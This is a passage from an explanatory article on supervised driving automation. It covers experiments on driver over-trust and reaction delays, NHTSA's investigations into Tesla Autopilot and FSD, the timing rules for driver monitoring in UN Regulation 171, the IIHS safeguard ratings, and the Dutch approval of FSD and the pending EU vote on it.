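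The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors' *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* discusses the NTSB's findings and argues for studying such crashes through human factors, the science of how people interact with machines. The driver was distracted, but an investigator also has to ask why someone who knew about the danger felt able to play a game.

### Drivers who saw the hazard and hit it

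Drivers sometimes fail to correct the car even when they are looking at the hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested 106 people in three test-track experiments with a car that drove itself very reliably but needed supervision. In two of the experiments, 76 people met a hazard that the car would not avoid, and 21 of them (28 percent) crashed into it while looking at it.

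*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up in detail and analyses, second by second, what those 76 people did. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg, Sweden, while a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The car followed another XC90, steered by a robot, at up to 70 km/h for half an hour.

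The researchers had told everyone to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary. They also explained that the car had limitations, giving examples that included objects in the lane. Sixty drivers learned this in classroom training and the other 16 from written instructions. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

After 30 minutes the test car came over a crest, and the driver could see either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car in the lane 206 m ahead, about 11 seconds away. The vehicle in front soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane when the test car was about three seconds from it. The test car didn't brake, steer or give a warning.

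All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. But among those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

#### Hands on the wheel made little difference

The researchers required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of them (30 percent) crashed. Of the 46 who were allowed to take their hands off, 12 (26 percent) crashed, so the requirement didn't prevent crashes here. It also didn't make drivers steer significantly earlier among the 60 people in the larger experiment.

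Keeping hands on the wheel may help with other errors. If the car suddenly jerks the wheel, someone holding it can resist by reflex. One Tesla user in the disengagement interviews said that taking over was easy because the system switches off when the wheel jerks against your hands. Lee and colleagues also cite a recent experiment in which people with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to silent failures. A driver approaching a rubbish bag gets no cue from the wheel, because the car's error is to do nothing.

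#### Trust made a large difference

After the test, the researchers asked each driver to rate, from one to seven, how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. They classed 46 people as high-trust, 26 as low-trust and four as in between. All 21 people who crashed were in the high-trust group.

The object came fully into view about two and a half seconds before the car reached it. The typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to distances of 37 m and 21 m from the object.

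Of the people who crashed, 95 percent said they had expected the car to act, despite the instructions. They had understood that the car might fail to avoid an object, but half an hour of smooth driving had apparently led them to believe it would not. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a person who expects the car to brake will wait longer to act as an object grows larger in the windscreen.

The trust scores need some caution because the researchers collected them after the event. A driver who has just hit a bag while waiting for the car to steer around it will naturally say he had trusted the car, so the scores may partly reflect the crash rather than explain it. The difference in expectations still explains the last few seconds more convincingly than inattention does, given where people were looking. Inattention probably contributed earlier, as about 70 percent of those who crashed had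 paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour.

The 28 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the missed share in ordinary supervised driving. The researchers chose a hard case with about three seconds' notice. The drivers also knew they were on a test track with a safety driver behind them, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything. On the other hand, they had advantages that a commuter lacks, since they had just received training, knew researchers were watching them and had supervised for only 30 minutes.

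If the 28 percent figure were correct, a machine would have to drive about 56,000 miles between dangerous errors to match a person who crashes every 200,000 miles. Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable to the driver that she is driving with an assistant.

### What a second's delay costs

Lee and colleagues, at the University of Leeds and Jaguar Land Rover, found a delay even after removing most of the reasons for over-trust. In a large moving simulator, 48 experienced drivers each drove through a town at 30 mph four times, twice by hand and twice supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. Half the drives were in daylight and half in the dark. Each drive lasted about nine minutes and had six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road or an oncoming car about to turn across it. In three of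 the six, the hazard became real and the driver had to act.

The researchers told the drivers that the system couldn't detect any hazards. Events came about once a minute, so the drivers had little time to get bored.

Glasses that tracked people's gaze showed that, in the events that became real hazards, they noticed the pedestrian or car equally early whether driving or supervising. But they braked or steered later when supervising, by about 1.0 second for a pedestrian from the left, 0.6 seconds for one from the right and 1.05 seconds for the oncoming car. People driving by hand often slowed before the pedestrian stepped out, while those supervising tended to wait until he had. People were also less likely to react to pedestrians who stayed on the pavement when supervising than when driving.

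Part of this delay may come from the instructions. The researchers asked people to keep the automation on as much as possible, and touching the brake switched it off, so slowing down as a precaution went against the instructions. Owners have a similar but weaker reason to hold back, since every precaution interrupts a system they have paid for. The other likely explanation is that a person who is already steering and using the pedals can adjust what she is doing, while a supervisor has to begin steering or braking.

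At 30 mph a car travels 13 m in the extra second, which can easily determine whether it hits a pedestrian. At motorway speeds, it travels much farther during the same delays.

| Time before the person acts | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 8 m | 19 m |
| 1 second | 13 m | 31 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 34 m | 78 m |
| 15 seconds | 201 m | 469 m |

Suppose a supervisor travelling at 70 mph sees a stopped lorry 120 m ahead. If she takes 1.5 seconds to press the brake, the car has 73 m left and stops in 61 m on a dry road. If she takes 2.5 seconds, it has only 42 m left and hits the lorry at about 39 mph. The extra second is roughly the delay in the Leeds simulator.

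The last row shows why Pratt doubted Level 3. He assumed that a disengaged driver might need 15 seconds of warning. At 65 mph, the car would always have to detect trouble about 1,500 feet (roughly 450 m) away. He thought this might be as hard as building a car that never needs a human driver.

### Errors too sudden to supervise

In all these experiments, the machine failed to react to something the person could see coming. A machine can also do something dangerous unprompted, such as pulling away at a red light, and even an attentive supervisor cannot anticipate that.

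NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025 into errors of this kind in about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The agency wanted to know in particular whether some of FSD's actions are too unexpected for the driver to supervise.

Many of the reports concern red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla on FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured people. In at least some, the car seems to have stopped at the light and then driven off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there.

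A driver is less likely to catch the car running a red light if it stops first. As it approaches the light, she can tell something is wrong if it doesn't slow down. Once it has stopped, she has good reason to think it has recognised the light, and may glance at the mirror or the screen. If the car then pulls away at 2 m/s² and she brakes after one second, it moves little more than a metre. If she takes 2.5 seconds, it stops almost 8 m from where it started, probably in the path of crossing traffic.

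Other reports describe FSD crossing double yellow lines or turning into the wrong side of the road, in some cases with little notice or chance to intervene. A car one metre from the centre line, moving sideways at one metre per second, crosses it in one second. If an oncoming car is 80 m away and both are doing 45 mph, they meet in two seconds. On the Swedish track, the typical high-trust driver started steering 1.4 seconds after the object came fully into view. A supervisor who took that long here would have 0.6 seconds left to steer back into the lane.

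For such errors, m can be close to 100 percent however conscientious the person is. An average missed share hides the difference between these errors and ones that leave time to react. A machine that errs rarely but abruptly can be more dangerous than one that errs ten times as often but gives its supervisor five seconds each time. A warning of what the car is about to do would help, but complainants alleged that FSD gave none.

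By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. It asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and showing what the software detected, what it planned and what the driver did. It also asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. The answers would give outsiders the best evidence so far of how many of these errors a driver could have caught.

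The existing reports don't show what share of the first driver's mistakes the second driver catches. Only three of the 44 complaints behind the document that opened the investigation involved a crash, so many of the drivers may have corrected the car in time. But carmakers have to report crashes, while a driver who brakes in time at a red light may never tell anyone. The complaints are also unverified. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was one of three federal inquiries into FSD under way at the time.

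Some fatal crashes involve errors that should be easier to catch. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 drove through a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Tesla's data confirmed that its driver assistance was on. A car that fails to slow for a stop sign normally gives an attentive driver some warning, unlike one that suddenly moves off. However, knowing that the system was on doesn't establish what the driver could see or what they did.

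In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report three more fatal crashes from federal filings and question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. Estimating m would require knowing when each error became visible and when the person reacted.

### Must a guard only "do no harm"?

Pratt thought most of these difficulties could be avoided by letting the person drive and having the machine guard her. His argument, from his 2016 talk, starts with the size of Toyota's fleet. Toyota made about 10 million cars a year. If each lasted around ten years, there were 100 million on the road, and at 10,000 miles a year each, they drove a trillion miles annually. The best self-driving programmes of the time had tested their cars over a few million miles, about a millionth as far.

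Pratt added that a handful of defects that cause accidents each year can threaten a carmaker's existence. A machine that does all the driving would therefore have to drive a trillion miles with only a few serious mistakes. Toyota couldn't sell the machine until it met that standard, so it wouldn't save any lives before then.

He held a guard to a much lower standard. Anti-lock brakes aren't expected to prevent every crash, only to not make things worse, and they have saved many lives. By the same reasoning, a guard that catches some of the driver's errors is worth having now, as long as it does no harm. He said it also avoids the handback problem, because the driver never stops driving.

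#### Two meanings of "do no harm"

The argument depends on what "do no harm" means. If the guard only has to prevent more crashes than it causes, the standard is fairly easy to meet. The guard that intervened needlessly once every 50,000 miles prevented three crashes per million miles and caused 0.2. Over a trillion miles, it would prevent three million crashes.

It would also cause 200,000 crashes. Some of the people in them would have been driving well until their car swerved or braked for no reason, and they would blame Toyota. If a few defects a year can destroy a carmaker, so can 200,000. Under the strict meaning, a guard must almost never cause a crash, so it has the same trillion-mile problem as a machine that drives.

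A guard has to decide constantly whether to intervene, even though, as Pratt pointed out, it drives the car for far less than 1 percent of the time. At an average of 30 mph, a car takes about 12 million seconds to cover 100,000 miles. A guard that intervenes needlessly once in that distance has correctly done nothing in every other second when it wasn't needed.

Engineers also cannot test whether a system meets the strict standard before the car goes on sale. To be 95 percent confident that it causes no more than ten crashes in a trillion miles, they would have to watch it drive 300 billion miles without causing one. Pratt hoped that simulation could provide much of the missing testing for both kinds of machine. A simulation can repeat a known scene millions of times, but its accuracy is limited by what its engineers know about real roads.

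Pratt's strongest point is that a guard can be useful even if it rarely intervenes. A guard that acts only in the clearest emergencies and catches 10 percent of dangerous errors still lowers the crash rate, as long as it causes almost no crashes itself, whereas a machine that can handle only 10 percent of bends is useless as a driver. Designers of a guard can therefore start with the easy cases and add harder ones as evidence comes in, much as carmakers moved from anti-lock brakes to stability control to automatic emergency braking, with results that are visible in crash data.

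Needless interventions can also be harmless, as most phantom braking was, but we can't assume the same of a guard that needlessly swerves or accelerates.

#### Does a machine that drives have to be near perfect?

RAND, an American research organisation, gives US rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. At those rates, a trillion miles of human driving would lead to about 10,900 deaths and 770,000 reported injuries. If a machine were twice as safe, about 5,450 people would still die over the same distance, half as many as with human drivers.

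Pratt knew this. In 2017 he doubted that Americans would accept machines that halved the country's 35,000 road deaths a year, because people have historically shown almost no tolerance for deaths caused by a machine's flaws. His near-perfection standard is therefore a prediction about what customers, courts and newspapers will accept. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should want the machine on the road as soon as it is reliably safer than people, because waiting until it is perfected would mean more deaths.

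About 275 million miles of driving without a death would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a machine is no deadlier than human drivers. That is a long way for a test fleet, but cars that together drive a trillion miles a year would cover it in under two and a half hours.

Pratt also did not predict how Tesla would proceed. Tesla sold a machine that drives long before it was close to perfect, and made the person responsible for catching its errors. This is commercially clever, because the machine only has to be good enough for the pair to work. Whether it is good enough depends on m. If the machine errs every 10,000 miles, the person has to catch more than 95 percent of its errors for the pair to be safer than the driver who crashes every 200,000 miles. The Swedish drivers caught a hard error 72 percent of the time, and an error like pulling away at a red light may be even harder to catch.

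#### Drivers who rely on the guard

A guard can also change how the person drives. Pratt admitted that someone with a guard could push the car nearer its limits and still feel safer, though he didn't want people to do this. Some volunteers did so in simulator experiments by Broad and colleagues.

In the earlier example, the guard cut crashes from 5 to 2.2 per million miles. If carelessness led the driver to make dangerous errors 2.4 times as often, the rate would return to 5. That would be a big change in behaviour, and she has little reason to become that careless when the guard hardly ever acts. She still has to steer round every bend herself, so she finds out quickly if she stops paying attention.

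Emergency override doesn't eliminate the handback problem. In Toyota's demonstration, Guardian steered for a sleeping driver, and at some point it had to wake him and return the wheel. Handbacks should happen far less often than with a supervised system, but the driver may be in much worse condition than someone who has been bored for half an hour.

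## How the car checks that its driver is watching

A driver who has supervised a reliable car for half an hour tends to pay less attention, often without noticing it. Carmakers therefore fit driver monitoring, which uses sensors to check whether she is watching the road and warns her when she doesn't seem to be. A supervised system needs this monitoring because the driver is the main safeguard against the machine's errors, while an emergency override system can work without it because the person is already busy driving.

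### What the sensors measure

The older method uses a sensor in the steering column to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the rim produces a little torque, which the software treats as a sign that the driver is holding the wheel. This is a crude test, because someone who holds the wheel lightly with both hands may produce almost no torque and get a warning, while someone with one heavy hand on the rim can look at her phone without getting one. Some cars have a touch sensor in the rim, which detects a light grip but can't detect whether the driver is looking at her phone.

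A cabin camera films the driver's face. Software finds her eyes and head in each image and estimates where she is looking and whether her eyes are open. These estimates measure something much closer to what a supervisor has to do, though they are less accurate when the camera can't see her eyes clearly. Some drivers also defeat the monitoring on purpose.

Even perfect sensors would show only where the driver's hands and eyes are. In its regulation on Level 2 systems, UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A driver can look straight at a stopped lorry while thinking about work, or notice the lorry and assume that the car will brake. Most of the drivers who hit an object on the Swedish test track had noticed it and assumed that the car would brake. Nearly all of them were looking ahead, so a cabin camera would have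 detected nothing to warn them about in the last seconds.

Hand sensors have had the same problem in real crashes. Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022) quotes an NHTSA document about Teslas on Autopilot that crashed at emergency scenes on motorways. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, every car had registered hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

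### From the first glance away to a stop

UN Regulation No. 171 requires a car to monitor both the driver's hands and her gaze, and it limits how long the car may wait before each warning. Suppose a driver is supervising a car at 110 km/h and turns to look at something on the passenger seat. If the carmaker uses all the time the regulation allows, this is what happens:

| Time since she looked away | What the car does | Distance travelled |
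|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asks her to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 seconds | Tells her to take control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 seconds | Starts to bring itself to a stop | 550 m |

The limits apply above 10 km/h. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Carmakers may warn earlier or skip steps, so a car could immediately demand a takeover if the driver's eyes were shut.

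The sequence for hands is slower. The car must prompt the driver to put her hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or up to ten if it can confirm that her eyes are on the road. It must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin stopping within ten seconds of that. These limits come from the regulation's original 2024 text, which did not yet cover hands-free driving.

Five seconds can be longer than a supervisor has to step in. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary queue at 110 km/h, she had 3.2 seconds to notice that the car wasn't braking and take over. She could look away for that whole time without getting a warning. The limits stop a driver from ignoring the road for long, but they can't ensure that she is looking when the car makes a mistake.

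Short glances are also hard to regulate. The regulation allows a car to treat its driver as attentive again after she has looked at the road for as little as a fifth of a second. Someone who kept looking down for four seconds and up for half a second would be watching the road 11 percent of the time. UNECE requires carmakers to have a strategy for repeated glances, such as an immediate warning, but largely leaves the details to them. It also asks for a way to check on a driver who has given no input for a long time, such as looking for signs of drowsiness.

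#### When the car stops itself

If the driver still hasn't responded, the car must stop safely. A car that can change lanes by itself must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder of a motorway, when that is possible and safe. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 110 km/h takes another 15 seconds, so the car may drive for over half a minute, and nearly 800 m, with nobody supervising it.

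Under SAE's description of Level 2, the driver acts last. A car that stops itself because she appears unable to act takes that last action from her. The regulation lets her override the system at any time by steering or using a pedal. But while she is asleep or unconscious, the system controls how and where the car stops, much as Guardian steered for the sleeping driver in Toyota's demonstration.

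A lockout, by contrast, makes her drive. If the system has had to begin more than one of these stops, the carmaker must prevent her from switching it on again until she restarts the car. That is a sensible penalty for a driver who was texting, but one who can hardly stay awake loses the system that was keeping her in the lane, so the car should also get her to stop and rest.

Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* describes a Porsche that warns a driver whose hands are off the wheel and finally ends its assistance if she doesn't respond. This is a worse design choice than stopping the car, because if the driver were unconscious, nobody would be driving unless a separate function stopped the car.

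Stopping can also be dangerous if the car can't leave the lane. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in motorway lanes at night in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, with driver assistance on. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted its accounts of the crashes as confidential business information, so the public can't tell whether the cars stopped because their drivers had not responded.

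### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

American cars don't have to follow Regulation 171, and for years Tesla monitored Autopilot drivers mainly by measuring steering torque. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 because of eleven incidents with stationary emergency vehicles, and broadened it in June 2022 to examine whether Autopilot's design undermined supervision.

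NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the result. The agency had analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside about half, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
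- In 145, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, apparently without meaning to, and the car drifted off the road.

The frontal crashes provide the clearest evidence about drivers' attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 of them for which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Investigators also found that, in 82 percent of the 135 crashes for which they examined drivers' actions, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. In 78 percent, the driver steered that late or not at all.

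One of these crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at motorway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, and someone died. NHTSA's inspectors concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

NHTSA examined only crashes, so its figures don't measure how often Autopilot's warnings brought a driver's eyes back to the road in time. But its central finding doesn't depend on that rate. The drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria and still hadn't reacted to hazards in plain view, so meeting the criteria was poor evidence that someone was supervising.

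In a different kind of failure, drivers switched off Autosteer by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough disengaged it but left cruise control on, so a driver who hadn't noticed would believe the car was still steering. NHTSA examined 55 crashes of this kind in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. Monitoring the driver's eyes would help only if she also looked at the display or felt the car drift, so drivers needed clearer signals about what the car was doing.

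NHTSA compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot checked only weakly that drivers were paying attention, yet let them use it in many places. It also resisted drivers' steering and switched off when they overcame the resistance. The other systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed automatically. Drivers learn from Autopilot's response to leave the wheel alone. The agency also thought the name Autopilot encouraged people to trust the system too much.

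It concluded that these choices had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States. In its recall report, Tesla stated that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also said that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

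The remedy was an over-the-air software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, used it away from motorways, or approached traffic lights and stop signs. It also suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. IoT World Today reports that drivers were suspended after the system had switched itself off three or five times because of inattention.

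Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99 percent, by the time of NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that need a garage visit reach so many cars, but the figure measures only whether the software was installed.

On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons. Updated cars had crashed in the same ways as before, and the agency's first tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

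By then there had been 20 such crashes, of which nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads and five followed accidental switch-offs. We can learn little from that number alone, because Tesla had updated about 1.8 million cars by the spring and nobody outside the company knew how far they had driven on Autopilot. The tests are better evidence. With the cabin camera's view blocked, NHTSA could find no difference in when the warnings began between the software from before the recall and the software from after it.

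Phil Koopman, who had analysed the supervision of self-driving prototypes, says in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that the recall did little to solve Autopilot's problems and that Tesla was testing how small a fix NHTSA would accept. Tesla sent the agency its first answers in July 2024 but asked for confidential treatment of the whole response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), so its side of the argument is hard to assess.

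The inquiry still appears to be open more than two and a half years after it began. Tesla no longer sells Autosteer on its own in North America, so NHTSA's decision will mostly affect older cars.

### Messages to drowsy drivers

In 2025 NHTSA questioned Tesla about a feature that prompted people driving by hand to "stay focused with FSD" when driver monitoring indicated that they were drowsy. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla that this recommended the system to someone who might be unable to supervise it. She was also concerned that it encouraged over-reliance and implied a higher level of automation than Level 2.

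Topka linked the prompt to two public statements from Tesla that August. In one, Tesla announced an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention", and in the other it promised fewer reminders, or "nags". She asked how Tesla reconciled the prompt and the statements with its manuals' instructions that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and remain attentive at all times.

The prompt has some merit, because a driver who is going to keep driving anyway could well be safer over the next ten minutes with FSD on. If someone falls asleep while driving by hand, the car will leave the road within seconds. With FSD on, the car may drive for a long time before the software makes a dangerous error, and it may stop if the cabin camera detects that the driver's eyes are closed.

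But the prompt may also affect whether she keeps driving, because it suggests to a tired driver who might have pulled over for a rest that she doesn't need to. An emergency override system could correct her steering and tell her to stop, without offering to drive. A supervised system could also advise her to stop, and offer to drive only as far as the nearest safe place.

Some owners already sleep while the system drives. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". The videos can't show how common this is, since people post what is unusual, but the remark fits the worry that over-trust grows as errors become rarer.

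Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, responded in September 2026 with a letter asking the US transportation secretary whether Tesla's camera still works when it can't see a driver's eyes properly. He wrote that the drowsiness prompt raised "a fundamentally different safety question". He is right to separate the two issues, because better cameras would fix the first, but even perfect drowsiness detection would only make the prompt appear more often.

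#### Phones

Tesla's manuals require drivers to remain attentive at all times, which rules out texting, but Elon Musk has publicly suggested that it is sometimes acceptable. A driver who can text for a minute without a warning from the car will probably conclude that texting is allowed, despite the manual.

Regulation 171 requires carmakers to design Level 2 systems to keep drivers from doing anything they couldn't do when driving by hand, so a phone that is off limits in an ordinary car is also off limits in a car with a Level 2 system. RDW writes that reading a newspaper with FSD on is neither permitted nor possible.

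### How carmakers' safeguards compare

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published the first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. IIHS calls partial automation a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer, so it rates only how well a system guards against misuse.

To earn a good rating from IIHS, a system has to monitor both the driver's gaze and her hand position, warn her by sight and sound when she is inattentive, and stop the car if she doesn't respond. The driver must start or confirm each lane change, and the car must not pull away by itself after a long stop or while she is looking elsewhere. The system must not discourage her from steering. It also must not work above 80 mph, or when automatic emergency braking or lane departure protection is switched off.

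None of the 14 systems earned a good rating. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. Here are five of them:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Shared steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Good |
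| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

A system's overall rating may not reflect how well it monitors the driver's attention. Ford's BlueCruise had better driver monitoring than the Lexus and General Motors systems but was rated "poor" overall, partly because drivers could use it with other safety features switched off. No system was rated "good" for driver monitoring, and only Ford's two systems were rated "acceptable".

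The ratings are also old. IIHS tested Tesla software from 2023, before the recall, and still listed the same 14 results in January 2026. The results fairly represent how carmakers approached the problem then, when most let a driver look away or take her hands off the wheel for too long, but they don't show how today's FSD would score. IIHS rates the design of the safeguards, so a good rating would not prove that drivers behave better after months of use. A driver who learns exactly when the warnings come could time her glances to avoid them.

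### The Dutch approval

European authorities have to decide whether a system is safe before anyone can buy it, whereas American carmakers certify their own cars and NHTSA investigates afterwards. The European decision on FSD has depended heavily on driver monitoring.

FSD doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that would let a car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, drivers could have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but not elsewhere. FSD also allows hands-free driving in towns, so Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, which requires an equivalent level of safety.

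RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather, with more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. The agency also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe. It compared this data with data from new Teslas without FSD, checked how Tesla had collected it, and had its own experts review the company's statistics.

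RDW concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because of "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". In its first explanation, in April, RDW had called the system safer than the others. Popa adds that Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch FSD on.

#### How strong is the safety claim?

Strict monitoring can reduce the share of errors that a driver misses because she is looking elsewhere, but it helps little when she is looking at the hazard and expects the car to act. Training may help her then, but it did not prevent many of the crashes in the Swedish experiment. FSD also drives in places where other systems don't, so it has more chances to make dangerous errors. To be at least as safe overall as those systems, it must either make few such errors or have a supervisor who catches more of them.

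The 1.8 million km is too short a distance to settle this by counting injuries. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would average less than one injury over that distance. RDW's comparison must therefore rest mainly on its own tests and on milder events, such as hard braking or takeovers. These can be useful, but someone has to show that they predict crashes. It also matters who drove the cars, because trained testers would probably supervise better than commuters.

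RDW may have good answers to all of this, but it hasn't published them. Popa reports that the assessment has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request. RDW says that carmakers share commercially sensitive information during an approval, which limits what it can lawfully disclose. That is a fair reason to withhold Tesla's software and designs, but a weaker one to withhold how often drivers failed to respond to a warning, the figure that would best support the claim about strict monitoring.

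ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports RDW's statement that the system contributes positively to road safety. ETSC wants proof that FSD adds a safety benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires, and that it creates no new risks. The first demand is stricter than the test RDW had to apply, which requires equivalent safety. A regulator can properly approve a convenience feature that is only as safe as what people already use. But RDW itself claimed a benefit, so it is reasonable to ask for the evidence.

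ETSC also cites the American investigations into FSD. RDW replies that the American and European versions are not comparable. That is a good reason not to apply American crash figures directly to Europe, but the concern about supervision remains because people in both places have the same limits on their attention.

RDW still monitors the system on the road. It now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can order changes. It reports about 24 million km driven in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. Other countries that accept the approval rely partly on this monitoring. According to ETSC, a Swiss representative asked in July whether RDW would also analyse the data for those countries, and RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there. ETSC would prefer independent investigators to examine such crashes and publish their findings,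 as in aviation, because a software fault affects every car with the same version.

### The European vote

At least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 percent of the population, must vote for FSD in a technical committee for it to be valid throughout the EU. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (April 2026) objects that this committee meets behind closed doors and would decide on the basis of one national approval. ETSC's letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, asks for an open and transparent process.

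The vote that many people expected in October 2026 did not take place. The committee set aside only 25 minutes on 6 October to continue its discussions, according to *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). The next meeting, due on 1 December, was moved to 15 December, according to *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026). As of early December, the member states had still not voted.

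About a dozen countries, most recently Italy, have individually accepted the Dutch approval, but Germany has not. Popa points out that the first five accepted it without testing the system themselves, as EU rules on mutual recognition allow.

Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla has made concessions in the European version, which now warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Drivers can now set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50 percent, and the setting returns to zero whenever the car starts. This brings FSD closer to the ordinary rules in Regulation 171, which don't let drivers set any default margin above the limit.

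The European Commission still considers further technical changes necessary before the system can be approved across the EU, and the Netherlands submitted a revised list of these changes on 10 November. If the member states reject the proposal, the existing national approvals will expire after six months, and drivers in those countries will lose a system they already use.

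## Continuous shared steering compared with taking turns

Driver monitoring is meant to keep a driver's attention on a task that no longer occupies her hands. In haptic shared control, she and the machine both steer all the time, instead of taking turns as they do in traded control. Her hands therefore stay busy, and neither she nor the machine is clearly the secondary driver.

### How the two forces add at the wheel

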